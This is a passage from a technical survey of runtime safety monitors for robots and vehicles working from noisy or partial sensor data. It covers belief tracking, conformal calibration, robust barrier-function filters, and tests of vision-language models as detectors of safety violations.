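R(observations) = max over all ways of choosing actions of Σₛ b(s) · r(s)

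In the doorway example, suppose a nearby lift opens unpredictably, and the chance of someone entering is 0.5 just after it opens and 0.05 otherwise. After one alarm, the probability that someone has entered is 0.32 if the lift stayed shut and 0.90 if it opened, and the monitor must report the higher value.

A monitor that discards probabilities is even more cautious. Junges and colleagues describe three successive readings in which the vehicle appears to cross the runway and clear it. A monitor that tracks only which states are possible must still include the state in which the vehicle is on the runway as the aircraft arrives. If the driver is known to keep moving, the probability of that state is about 0.0001.

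The worst case can take a lot of computation to find, because each way of choosing leads to a different belief and the monitor has to track them all. Junges and colleagues constructed models with 2n + 1 states that require 2ⁿ beliefs, so a model with 41 states can require more than a million. Dropping beliefs that look harmless is unsafe, since later observations can turn any of them into the worst case. Rounding small probabilities down to zero is also unsafe, and the resulting error has no upper limit.

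Their alternative lays out every path the system could have taken over the length of the recording and sends the paths that contradict the observations back to the start. Standard software then finds the highest probability of reaching a bad outcome. Computing time grows only polynomially, but memory use increases with every observation. In a test with a more complicated sensor model for the aircraft, tracking beliefs exceeded the limit of one second per observation before the hundredth observation on all 50 recordings, while the alternative reached the hundredth observation on all 50. On several simpler models, tracking beliefs worked well because the unknown choices hardly affected them.

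### Ideal and cautious monitors

*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) defines an ideal monitor, M*, as a standard for comparing monitors. M* is the function of the observations with the smallest mean squared error from the true risk. For every record τ of observations, it reports the average risk over all executions that could have produced τ, weighted by their probabilities. If the system is a known hidden Markov model, the forward algorithm computes this average.

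The ideal monitor can still be wrong about a particular case. After two alarms, it reports a 0.79 probability that someone is in the doorway. Over many such cases, the doorway will be empty in 21% of them, and an alarm raised at this point will be false in those cases. Processing the same readings better cannot reduce that error rate.

A cautious monitor never reports less risk than the ideal one, so M(τ) ≥ M*(τ) for every τ. Because caution is defined relative to the ideal monitor, not the truth, a cautious monitor can still miss violations. For example, with a threshold of 0.5, a monitor that reports 0.35 after the first alarm is cautious but gives no warning, even if someone has just walked in. A monitor that always reports 1 is also cautious, but useless. Skurka and colleagues therefore look for a cautious monitor as close to the ideal as possible.

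They build one by learning an interval for each transition probability from simulated runs, during which the true states are available. Every interval starts out almost as wide as possible. When new data fit the current interval, each end of it moves to

(n × old value + k) / (n + N)

where N is how often the system was in the starting state, k is how often it then made the transition, and n is the weight given to earlier evidence. Suppose that the interval for entering the doorway starts at 0.01 to 0.99 with n = 10, and that people enter in 5 of 100 steps. The new interval is 0.046 to 0.135. After one alarm, the probability of a person is then between 0.30 and 0.59, and a cautious monitor reports 0.59. With ten times as much data at the same rate, it would report 0.36, close to the ideal 0.32.

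The monitor is certain to be cautious only if every true probability lies inside its interval. The learning method is guaranteed to converge to the true probabilities as the data grow without limit, but an unlucky finite sample can produce intervals that exclude them. To use data efficiently, Skurka and colleagues measured the gap between the lowest and highest risk estimates for each sampled record, and collected more runs similar to the records with the widest gaps.

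They tested the method on simulated landings, on a task in which one robot tracks another, and on the board game snakes and ladders. In one version of the robot task, a model that learned single probabilities from the same data underestimated the risk for almost half of the records, while the interval model almost never did. At nearly every threshold, the interval model also missed fewer violations than the ideal monitor, because its estimates are deliberately higher, and it raised only slightly more false alarms. The exception was a version of snakes and ladders in which they withheld some of the state variables from the learner. The same problem could arise in real systems, where engineers rarely know every relevant variable. The method also scaled poorly. Two of the landing models had tens of thousands of transitions or more. Learning had not finished after 12 hours on the larger one,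 and every method's estimates were far from the ideal on the other.

### Learning a monitor and then verifying it

Even with a perfect model, the forward algorithm may be too slow or too complicated for a small safety computer. In *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models*, van der Maas and Junges (2025) replace it with a finite automaton that reads the observations and does no probability calculations while the system runs. In their small example, a car may be on a dry road, on ice or off the road, and a sensor reports "icy" in the last two cases. The probability that the car is off the road is 10% after the readings "dry, icy" and 59% after "dry, icy, icy". With a threshold of 25%, an automaton that raises an alarm after two icy readings in a row gives the right answer for every record of up to three readings.

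The learning procedure queries the risk of particular records until it can propose an automaton. A verification program then searches for records that the automaton misclassifies. If it finds one, the procedure corrects the automaton and repeats the check. If it finds none, the automaton is correct for every record up to the chosen length. The search is hard in general (coNP-complete), but it succeeded for a model with about 10²² possible records. Van der Maas and Junges compared this method with checking each proposed automaton on up to 100,000 random records. In 6 of 38 tests, the automaton that passed the random check missed alarms.

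A missed alarm here is a record whose risk is above the threshold but for which the automaton raises no alarm. This is narrower than a missed violation. In the car example, the correct automaton raises no alarm after the readings "dry, icy", even though one in ten cars with those readings is already off the road. Verification ensures that the monitor classifies its readings correctly under the model, but it doesn't add information to the readings or correct errors in the model.

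The method also allows two thresholds, between which either answer is acceptable. This made the learned automata two to five times smaller and sped up learning considerably on some tasks.

### Violations that no monitor can detect

If a safe execution and an unsafe execution produce the same observations, no monitor that uses only those observations can tell them apart. A deterministic monitor returns the same verdict for both, so it is wrong about one. Randomizing the verdict does not help, because a monitor that raises an alarm with probability a on those observations gives a false alarm in the safe case with probability a and misses the violation in the unsafe case with probability 1 − a, so the two error rates always add up to 1.

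Sensors are usually noisy, so two executions may produce the same record on some occasions and different ones on others. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two executions give to any set of records. It is 0 if the executions look identical and 1 if they can always be told apart. Let A be the set of records on which the monitor raises an alarm. The false-alarm rate is then P_safe(A), the miss rate is 1 − P_unsafe(A), and so

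miss rate + false-alarm rate = 1 − (P_unsafe(A) − P_safe(A)) ≥ 1 − δ

For one reading of the doorway detector, δ is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the two error rates must add up to at least 0.2. Following the detector achieves this minimum, with each error rate at 10%. If a person is either in the doorway for three independent readings or absent for all three, a majority vote reduces each error rate to 2.8%. If a parked trolley hides the doorway from the detector, δ is 0 however many readings the monitor collects.

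*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) contains an impossibility theorem of this kind for systems that decide while running which actions to allow. The theorem applies even if the system can make random choices or probe its surroundings, as long as the probing does not distinguish the two situations. To operate safely, either designers must prove beforehand that the system never enters the ambiguous unsafe state, or the system must take only actions that are safe in both situations.

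Designers could use either option for the robot whose elbow may be touching a toaster outside the camera's view. They could keep the arm several centimetres away from anything the robot cannot see, or limit the robot to movements that would do no harm even if it were touching the toaster. Either option makes the robot slower or less capable, but neither requires it to find out whether contact has occurred. A touch sensor on the elbow would also help, because the robot's observations would then differ depending on whether the elbow was touching the toaster.

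### When the verdict is "unknown"

A monitor can also return an inconclusive verdict. This can happen because the run is unfinished or, as the lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) explain, because the monitor observes only some of what happens.

Lost messages can hide a violation or create a false one, so *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (2020) presents a way to build monitors specifically for incomplete streams. Waiting for late messages and sorting them works only if every message eventually arrives. *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) instead uses a logic with a third truth value. The monitor reports true or false as soon as the messages it has received determine the verdict, regardless of what the missing ones contain. Until then, the verdict is unknown.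 The prototype processed hundreds of events per second with messages arriving out of order.

SafeManip's grasp rule requires a grasped object to stay steady until its release. Suppose the robot has a steady grasp in frame 2 and frame 3 is missing. If frame 4 shows a steady grasp, the verdict on the run so far is unknown, because the object may have slipped in frame 3. If frame 4 shows the object grasped but unsteady, the rule is broken regardless of what happened in frame 3.

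Ferguson and colleagues put such reasoning into a formal logic called EDMon. Its "determines" operator, D, marks the statements that must be true given the signal sent so far, whatever happens next. Other operators describe what a faulty channel may do to that signal. Together, they can express whether a conclusion would hold under every fault of a given type. For example, if the channel has corrupted at most one frame, a single frame reporting contact with the toaster doesn't prove that the robot touched it, since that frame may be the corrupted one. Two such frames do prove contact, because at least one must be genuine. This justifies requiring two alarms in a row, but only if there is at most one error.

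The logic has no probabilities, which limits its use for ordinary sensors. The doorway detector can fire when nobody is there and fail to fire when someone is, so no record ever rules out either possibility. A monitor that reports only what is certain would therefore always output "unknown", even after ten alarms in a row, when the hidden Markov model would give a probability of about 97% that someone is there.

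### Choosing which sensor to read next

So far the monitor has taken whatever readings it receives. If it has several sensors and cannot read them all, because of limited bandwidth or power, it can choose the one that will tell it most about safety. Udupa and Fu measure this with entropy, which for a yes-or-no question with probability p is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit when p is one half and 0 when the answer is certain. After one alarm at the doorway, the predicted probability for the next step is 0.29 and the entropy is 0.87 bits. Reading the detector again would reduce the entropy to 0.42 bits on average, while reading a sensor in an unrelated corridor would leave it at 0.87.

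Udupa and Fu's monitor forecasts the probability of a violation between now and k steps ahead. A neural network learns which sensor to read to keep the entropy of that forecast low. The method penalizes sensor use and adds a further penalty for switching sensors.

Udupa and Fu tested their monitor in a simulated building with 45 locations. A robot had to collect a chemical from one laboratory before going to another, without colliding with either of two moving obstacles. The monitor could read at most one of its ten proximity sensors per step. Each sensor covered a few locations and failed to detect what was there 15% of the time. Udupa and Fu compared the monitor with one that chose sensors at random and with an oracle that always had access to the true state. They measured forecast accuracy with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual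 outcome. Lower scores are better.

| Steps ahead | Random choice | Learned choice | Oracle | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.179 | 0.056 | 0.015 | 75% |
| 5 | 0.193 | 0.094 | 0.058 | 73% |
| 15 | 0.201 | 0.140 | 0.112 | 69% |

The learned monitor closed 69–75% of the gap between random choice and the oracle, and spent about 12–15% less on sensing than random choice did. But random choice is a weak baseline, and Udupa and Fu did not test a simple rule such as reading the sensor closest to the robot's most likely position. Their monitor also had the exact probabilities that governed the simulation, which no monitor in a real building would have.

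The oracle has access to the exact current state, so its errors come only from the randomness of the future. One step ahead, its error score is about a quarter of the learned monitor's, so most of the learned monitor's error comes from having to infer the current state from sensors. At 15 steps, the oracle's score is about 80% of the learned monitor's, so even perfect sensors would remove only about a fifth of the error.

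## Guarantees that allow for sensor error

The probabilities in the previous section came from a model of how people move and how detectors fail. Without such a model, engineers can still give guarantees about a sensor-based verdict if they know a limit on the sensor's error or have labelled runs that show how large the error usually is. Both approaches make the system more cautious, so the monitor leaves some runs undecided or the robot sometimes stops when nothing is wrong.

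### The margin of a temporal rule

For a single predicate, the robustness margin is the value of a function h that is positive when the predicate is true and negative when it is false. For the rule about staying 10 cm from a person, h is the distance minus 10 cm. Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, give the usual recipe for building the margin of a longer rule from its parts:

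- "A and B" has the smaller of the two margins.
- "A or B" has the larger.
- "Always A" has the smallest margin that A reaches at any step.
- "Eventually A" has the largest.

Suppose a rule requires a robot to stay at least 10 cm from a person at all times and to come within 5 cm of a bowl at some point. If the robot gets no closer than 14 cm to the person and comes within 2 cm of the bowl, the two parts of the rule have margins of 4 cm and 3 cm, and the whole rule has a margin of 3 cm.

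*STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes* (2021) describes the underlying idea as the amount of noise that a signal can take before the verdict flips. The recipe approximates that amount with little computation. Its result can be too low but, according to *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016), never too high. For example, "x is above 0 or below 1" is true for every number, so no noise could make it false, yet at x = 0.5 the recipe gives a margin of only 0.5. Underestimating the margin makes the monitor less decisive but does not make it less safe.

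### What a limit on the error guarantees

Suppose that the state estimate is never off by more than e, and that each function h changes by at most L when the state changes by one unit. Then at every step

|h(estimated state) − h(true state)| ≤ L · e

The rest of the rule only takes minimums and maximums of such values. If no number in a list changes by more than L · e, neither the smallest nor the largest can change by more than that. A "not" only reverses the sign. The same limit therefore applies to the whole rule, however many parts it has:

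|ρ(estimated run) − ρ(true run)| ≤ L · e

*Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (2026) gives the full proof. If the margin computed from the estimates is above L · e, the true margin is positive and the robot kept the rule. If it is below −L · e, the robot broke the rule. Between those two values, the result is undecided.

The table applies this to the 10 cm rule with a sensor that is never off by more than 3 cm. Here L is 1, because a 1 cm change in distance changes h by 1 cm.

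| Closest estimated distance | Estimated margin | Closest true distance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 cm | +4 cm | 11–17 cm | kept |
| 12 cm | +2 cm | 9–15 cm | undecided |
| 6 cm | −4 cm | 3–9 cm | broken |

If the required distance also grew with the robot's speed, say by half a second of travel, a speed error of 4 cm per second would add another 2 cm, and the undecided band would extend 5 cm on either side.

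The length of the run doesn't matter, because the limit holds in every frame. But real sensors rarely have such a limit. If the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 cm, it would exceed 9 cm in about 0.27% of frames, or nearly 200 times an hour at 20 frames per second. When a network fails to detect a person, its error has no limit.

*Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* also covers error limits that are sometimes exceeded. The reference verdict and the sensor-based verdict can differ only if the error exceeded the limit or the true margin was within that limit of zero. If the error exceeds 3 cm at some point in 5% of runs, and the true margin is within 3 cm of zero in 4% of runs, the verdicts differ in at most 9% of runs. A sensor may therefore be accurate enough for robots that keep well clear of people but not for robots that work right at the permitted distance.

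Predicates learned from examples cause a different difficulty. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) point out that a classifier trained on "safe" and "unsafe" labels tends to jump at the boundary, which makes L very large. If its output rises from −1 to +1 within a millimetre, L is 2 per millimetre. A position error of 1 cm then gives L · e = 20, and an output that stays between −1 and 1 is never large enough to guarantee the verdict despite that error. Their training method penalizes steep slopes so that the output changes gradually, and it needs no extra labels.

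### Barrier functions with an allowance for error

A safety filter replaces an action before it breaks a rule, so it has to consider how fast the margin is shrinking. A control barrier function is a margin h for a single moment, together with a condition on the robot's next action:

rate of change of h ≥ −α · h

Here α is a positive constant. The condition allows h to fall quickly far from the boundary but does not allow it to fall at the boundary itself, where h is zero. The filter picks the action closest to the planned one among those that meet the condition.

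When a robot moves straight towards a person standing still, h falls as fast as the robot moves, because h is the distance minus 10 cm. The condition therefore limits the robot's speed to α times h. With α equal to 1 per second, the limit at a distance of 30 cm is 20 cm per second.

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, added an allowance for errors in the estimated state. Their condition is

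drift + effect of the action − e · (L₁ + L₂ + L₃ · size of the action) ≥ −α · h

The drift is how fast h would change if the robot did nothing. The filter computes every term from the estimated state, and the constants L₁, L₂ and L₃ limit how much the drift, α · h and the effect of the action, respectively, can change per unit of change in the state. For the robot approaching a person, L₁ and L₃ are zero and L₂ is α. An error of up to 3 cm lowers the speed limit at an estimated 30 cm from 20 to 17 cm per second, as if the person stood 3 cm closer. Where L₃ is not zero, the allowance grows with the action, because uncertainty about an action's effect adds more risk when the action is forceful.

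If e is too large, no action may satisfy the condition. Dean and colleagues worked out how much error the filter can tolerate in each state and used the result to decide where a vision model needs the most training images. They tested the filter on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled machine that has to balance. When they added a constant error to the measured tilt, the machine left the safe set with an ordinary barrier function but stayed inside it with the adjusted one. The outcome was the same with a camera model trained on 800 labelled images, although the theorem did not strictly cover that run because the largest estimation error was 0.201, slightly above the 0.2 that the filter allowed for. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues later ran a version of the method on a physical Segway with a stereo camera (*Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, 2021).

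The theorem assumes that each measurement uniquely determines the true state, even if the software recovers that state imperfectly. It therefore does not cover cases where part of the scene is hidden from the sensor, such as an elbow behind a toaster.

*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) compared more recent filters and found two typical failures. Filters that add an allowance for error at the estimated state tend to permit collisions as the error grows. Filters that look for one action safe in every possible true state tend to hesitate. If the obstacle may be slightly to the left or slightly to the right, steering either way is unsafe in some possible state.

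Their own filter assumes the worst case for the drift but computes the effect of the action only at the estimated state. After the filter chooses an action, a further calculation can sometimes certify that the action is safe for every state within the error limit. A second version replaces the worst-case calculation with a neural network, which is faster and less cautious but has no formal guarantee. The table gives results for 1,000 simulated drone flights per filter and error level.

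| Filter | Unsafe flights, error level 0.1 | Unsafe flights, error level 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier function | 0.1% | 17.7% |
| Adaptive allowance at the estimate | 0% | 15.7% |
| One action for every possible state | 0% | 0% |
| Worst-case drift (new) | 0% | 0% |
| Learned allowance (new) | 0% | 0% |

The filter that covers every possible state also had no unsafe flights, but 2–3% of its flights did not reach the goal in time. It needed 45 milliseconds per step, compared with about 2 for the worst-case version and less than 1 for the learned one.

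Rober and colleagues then tested the learned version on a robot dog whose position estimate lagged by up to 18% of the distance travelled, and they added an offset of 15 cm. The robot hit an obstacle in three of ten trials with the ordinary filter and in none of ten with the learned one. This is weak evidence, because if both filters were equally safe, all three collisions would happen with the ordinary one about 10% of the time. The team had also set the error limit to cover the lag and the offset, which they knew about in advance.

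### A threshold from 50 labelled runs

Engineers who do not know a hard limit can measure the errors in runs where a simulator or motion capture supplies the true state. Split conformal prediction turns these measurements into a threshold with a known error rate, without assuming a bell curve or any other shape. With 50 calibration runs and an error level of 10%, it works as follows:

1. Train the estimator on other data and then leave it unchanged.
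2. Record 50 new runs, with both the sensor data and the true state.
3. Give each run one score, the largest amount by which the estimated margin exceeded the true margin at any step.
4. Sort the scores and compute the rank (50 + 1) × 0.9 = 45.9, rounded up to 46. The threshold is the 46th smallest score. Suppose it is 4 cm.
5. In use, subtract 4 cm from every estimated margin and report "safe" only if the result is still positive.

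The survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves the guarantee by counting. If a 51st run comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 46/51 chance, or 90.2%, of being among the lowest 46, in which case subtracting 4 cm is enough at every step. Kapoor and colleagues also use labelled runs to set their embedding thresholds, but those thresholds have no such guarantee.

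A stricter error level requires more runs, with a minimum of 9 for 10%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. With fewer runs, the required rank is beyond the end of the list, so the threshold is infinite and the monitor never reports "safe".

The 90% success rate is an average over the sets of 50 calibration runs that the engineers might have collected, but they have only one set. The survey gives the distribution of the true success rate across such sets. With 50 runs, the rate is between about 83% and 96% for nine sets in ten. Engineers with an unlucky set could therefore have an error rate of 17% while believing it is 10%, and only more calibration runs would narrow the range.

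### Whole runs and single moments

The 50 runs may contain 50,000 frames, but frames from the same run are not independent tests because they share the same lighting, person and calibration fault. They resemble each other more than they resemble frames from a new run. A per-frame error rate would also be of little use for an "always" rule, since a 10% rate could put a bad frame in almost every run.

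Hoxha and colleagues measured how much less a monitor can certify when its guarantee must cover a whole run. They drew bird's-eye images from recorded traffic in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and trained a network to estimate safety margins from the images alone. One calibration gave bounds that were valid at every moment of a run with 90% probability, and another gave the same probability only for a single random moment per run. For a rule about clearance in front of the car over five consecutive frames, the monitor certified 96.9% of moments as safe under the single-moment guarantee and 64.1% under the whole-run guarantee. For another rule, which was true at 62% of moments, it certified 32.6% and 4.3%.

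The weaker guarantee also has a serious gap when violations are rare. One rule in the tests was true at 96% of moments. The monitor certified 85% of all moments as safe and was right about 98.5% of those, but it also certified almost a third of the moments that violated the rule. The monitor could have missed every violation and still met the guarantee, because the guarantee allows errors at 10% of moments and only 4% contained a violation. In such cases, engineers need a separate error rate for the unsafe moments.

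For temporal rules, the result also depends on where the calibration takes place. The network can estimate the margin in each frame and combine the estimates afterwards, or estimate the margin of the whole time window directly. For front clearance over 17 frames, the direct estimate certified more moments under the weaker guarantee (85.5% versus 74.4%) but fewer under the stronger one (40.7% versus 65.5%). In either case, one calibration covers every "and" and "or" combination of the statements, because taking a minimum or maximum does not enlarge errors.

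### New policies, rooms and cameras

The counting argument requires exchangeability, which *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines as a joint distribution that stays the same when the scores are reordered. If someone shuffled the 50 calibration runs and the new one, it should be impossible to tell from the scores which run is new. More camera glare than in the calibration runs, or a room with glass furniture that those runs never included, would break exchangeability.

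A new policy also breaks the guarantee, even with the same camera in the same room. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, give the example of a pedestrian who crosses in front of a slow car but may behave differently if the car accelerates. The problem is circular because calibration sets the safety distance, the distance changes how the car drives, and the driving changes the pedestrian behaviour that the calibration was based on.

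*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026), a paper about optimization software, proves that a change in conditions lowers the guaranteed rate by at most the size of the change. It measures that size by total variation, the largest difference in probability that the old and new conditions give to any event. A 90% guarantee therefore becomes 70% under a change of 0.2. To keep 90% under a change of 0.05, an engineer would calibrate at an error level of 5% and use the 49th smallest of the 50 scores. With only 50 runs, this correction works only for changes up to about 0.08.

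Methods from 2025 and 2026 deal with changed conditions in several ways:

- **Reweighting the calibration runs.** Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, estimate how much more or less common each kind of run is in deployment. If glare occurs in 10% of calibration runs but 30% of deployed ones, each run with glare counts three times and each of the others about 0.78 times. This cannot help with conditions that never occurred during calibration.
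- **Assuming a maximum change.** *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes monitors that enlarge the threshold for the largest change the engineers consider possible. The monitor then computes the worst margin of the temporal rule over every course of events within the enlarged range, and a negative result triggers a safety override.
- **Generating new conditions.** Rahaman, Deshmukh and Hota (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, use a diffusion model, a type of generative neural network, to produce data for the changed environment, and add an allowance for the difference between the generated data and reality.
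- **Limiting the effect of each new policy.** Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues calculate how far a change in the car's driving could move the pedestrian and add that to the calibrated distance. If calibration gives 1.2 metres and the new policy could shift the pedestrian by 0.3 metres, the car keeps 1.5 metres away until data from the new policy allow another calibration.

All of these need some knowledge of the deployment conditions, such as sample data or a limit on how much they can differ. If that limit is only a guess, the guarantee may not hold.

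### Safe actions refused at the same miss rate

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, November 2026) applies calibration only to unsafe cases, which closes the gap in the Waymo example. Its filters evaluate actions from a latent state, the compact description that a neural network computes from camera images and other readings. In the study, a simulated ball rolls through a maze with a randomly placed block that appears only in the images. An action counts as a hazard if it makes the ball hit a wall or the block, either immediately or while the ball brakes afterwards.

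Mootz and colleagues took one hazard from each of 598 calibration episodes and set each filter's threshold so that the filter would accept a new hazard with a probability of at most 2%. They compared three sources for the latent state. The first was the planner's world model, a network trained to predict how the latent state will change. The second was the same kind of model, but also trained on safety labels. The third was a separate encoder network trained only on the safety labels.

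| Source of the latent state | Hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's world model | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| World model with safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

The filters miss about the same share of hazards, but the separate encoder's filter refuses half as many safe actions. Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but 37% of its episodes ended against a wall and 11% against the block. With the separate encoder's filter, those figures fell to 6% and 1%.

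The difference comes from information missing from the latent state. Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that were identical except for the position of the block, so the same action was hazardous in one and safe in the other. The filter on the planner's latent state classified both scenes the same way in every pair. The block was visible in the images, but predicting the next latent state had not required the network to represent it. The separate encoder's filter classified both scenes correctly in 86% of the pairs.

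To measure this loss directly, Mootz and colleagues grouped similar latent states and actions into cells. A filter that makes one decision per cell must reject every safe action that shares a cell with a hazard if it is to accept no hazard in the data. Those actions made up 96–97% of safe actions for the planner's latent state, 94–96% for the version with safety labels and 44–46% for the separate encoder. The exact values depend on cell size, and the calibrated filters do better because they can make distinctions within a cell.

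Even with the simulator's true positions as input, the same small classifier refused 25.9% of safe actions, more than it did with the separate encoder. The input has to contain the right information in a form that the classifier can learn from.

The 2% guarantee is an average over all hazards, so a filter that could not detect the block met it while accepting 15% of the hazards the block caused. The guarantee also applies to the random actions in the recorded data, not to the actions a planner chooses, and the study covers only one maze and one world model.

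### Deliberate corruption

Calibration assumes that errors in use will resemble those in the labelled runs, but someone who tampers with the readings has no reason to keep to that pattern. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, October 2026) examines this problem for monitors in mobile phone networks that switch from a learned controller to a verified fallback when the network nears an unsafe state. Engineers can measure the rate of random error and use it to calculate a limit on the risk, but deliberate corruption has no such rate. If enough of the measurements are corrupt, a safe and an unsafe course of events can look identical, and no monitor that uses only those measurements can tell them apart, however well it did in ordinary tests. The guarantee holds only if the measurements are redundant enough to show whether the system is within the safety boundary despite the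 corrupted ones.

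## Simulation experiments that compare the two kinds of verdict

In simulation, researchers can save both the true state and the camera images of a run and compute a verdict from each. Any disagreement comes from the monitor. Disagreements are harder to attribute when the monitor also acts as a safety filter, because a wrong verdict changes how the robot moves and so affects the rest of the run. Experiments from 2026 include both designs, and some filters meant to work from sensors still receive part of the true state.

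### One recording, two verdicts

Kapoor and colleagues used the cleaner design to test their embedding monitor, which compares each camera image with reference images. They ran several tests, including the simulated vehicle runs described earlier, which gave F1 scores of 0.80–0.85.

A worked example shows that a small change in the threshold can change the verdict. The rule is that the gripper must never hold the object, and the reference images show the object not grasped. Over four frames, the distance to the nearest reference image is 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. With a threshold of 0.409, the margins (threshold minus distance) are 0.082, 0.035, 0.006 and −0.018. The monitor reports a violation in the fourth frame because the margin is negative, and the gripper has in fact closed on the object in that frame. With a threshold of 0.43, the monitor would have missed the grasp.

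Kapoor and colleagues also used conformal prediction to calibrate a threshold that favours recall. For each labelled run, they took the frames where the predicate really held and recorded the largest distance from the reference image. The resulting threshold gives the monitor at least a 90% chance of detecting every such frame in a new run.

In the vehicle runs, the calibrated threshold raised recall only for reaching the goal. The only safety predicate in the test was entering the zone around the obstacle. Its recall fell slightly, from 0.94 to 0.92, and about three in ten alarms were false at either setting. The combined rule "reach the goal and avoid the obstacle" had exactly the same scores as reaching the goal alone, because the two areas are in different corners and a vehicle at the goal is never near the obstacle. This result therefore adds no evidence about safety.

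Kapoor and colleagues also tested their monitor on simulated robot arms, using the simulator's rewards and state variables as the reference. They compared it with two methods that measure how unusual an image is relative to images from successful runs. The table gives F1 scores.

| Task | Embedding distance | logpZO | PCA-kmeans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 0.897 | 0.844 | 0.852 |
| Sorting blocks by colour | 0.593 | 0.534 | 0.585 |
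| Picking up and placing an object | 0.961 | 0.992 | 0.815 |
| Average | 0.817 | 0.790 | 0.751 |

With the calibrated threshold, the average for embedding distance fell to 0.789, the same as logpZO's. All three methods did worst on the sorting task. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar scenes in this task change the embedding in ambiguous ways.

### A test on real video

Kapoor and colleagues then used DROID, a collection of recordings of real robot arms. Real recordings contain no simulator state, so the reference came from the gripper's position reading, or from hand labels where that reading was not enough. On five recordings, the embedding monitor had a mean F1 of 0.813, while a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images, scored 0.390. The comparison is weak evidence about such models in general, because the one tested was Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model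 from 2024. Qwen2-VL-2B still did better than the embedding monitor on the task with the most phases (0.585 against 0.531).

In a further test on 15 recordings, the predicate "the gripper has released the object" matched the reference in only 16% of frames, with a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.16. These figures imply that the monitor reported a release in nearly every frame, possibly because an open gripper approaching an object looks much like one that has just let go.

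The monitor nevertheless got the order of grasp and release right in all 15 recordings. This is weak evidence that it can detect releases, since a monitor that always reports a release will find one after any grasp. Such a monitor would never report a drop under SafeManip's rule that a grasped object must stay steady until its release. The reference counted a release only after a grasp, while the embedding predicate used one frame at a time. Making the automaton require a grasp first would at least remove the false releases before the first grasp.

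Monitors that infer violations indirectly can miss real ones, even when no camera is involved. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) examines simulated agents that follow written directions through buildings. The simulator, Habitat, flags a collision whenever it has to shorten a requested movement. Some navigation software cannot read this flag and instead infers a collision when the agent fails to move. If an agent tries to move 25 cm but slides 10 cm along a wall, Habitat flags a collision, but the software does not infer one because the agent moved. The paper applies both definitions to the same episodes and measures the share of episodes with contact that the inferred definition classifies as collision-free.

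### Vision-language models as violation detectors

A vision-language model could in principle replace many separate detectors, because a user can describe each new rule in words. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) tested eleven such models on 500 moments from simulated runs, half of them violations. Each image combined a view of the scene with one from the robot's wrist, and the prompt named the objects to avoid. A moment counted as a violation if an avoided object had toppled, or if the simulator recorded contact between that object and the robot, something the robot held or something it had pushed.

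| Model | Violations caught | False alarms on safe images |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 56.4% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 55.2% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.2% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.0% | 25.2% |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 85.6% | 64.4% |
| Five other models | 0–9.2% | 0–2.0% |

The most accurate model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, missed 44% of violations. RoboBrain2.0-32B caught more, but it also raised an alarm on most safe images. Five models labeled almost every image safe, which gave them an accuracy of 50–54% on this evenly split set.

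The images came from a collection of 5,000 runs, 88.6% of which contain a violation, because Tabbara and colleagues placed obstacles where the robot was likely to hit them. A monitor that raised an alarm on every run would be right 88.6% of the time. In the image test, half of the images showed a violation, and 92% of Gemini's alarms were real. If only 5% of images showed a violation, 38% of its alarms would be real at the same error rates. But its false-alarm rate might be lower in ordinary use, since most of the runs took place close to obstacles.

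Showing the models ten consecutive frames did not solve the problem. Gemini caught 37.6% of the sequences that contained a violation, and GPT-5.5 caught 36.0%. These figures are not directly comparable with those for single images, because one brief contact made a whole sequence count as a violation. Some models also had trouble with more basic questions. Gemini identified the object closest to the gripper in 73% of images, and no other model exceeded 53%.

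The reviewers in the SafeStage study missed only about 4% of violations, but they watched whole runs. Without a human score on the same still images, it is unclear how many of the missed contacts were visible in them. The results cover models available by August 2026, and newer ones may do better.

### The same filter trained on true state and on images

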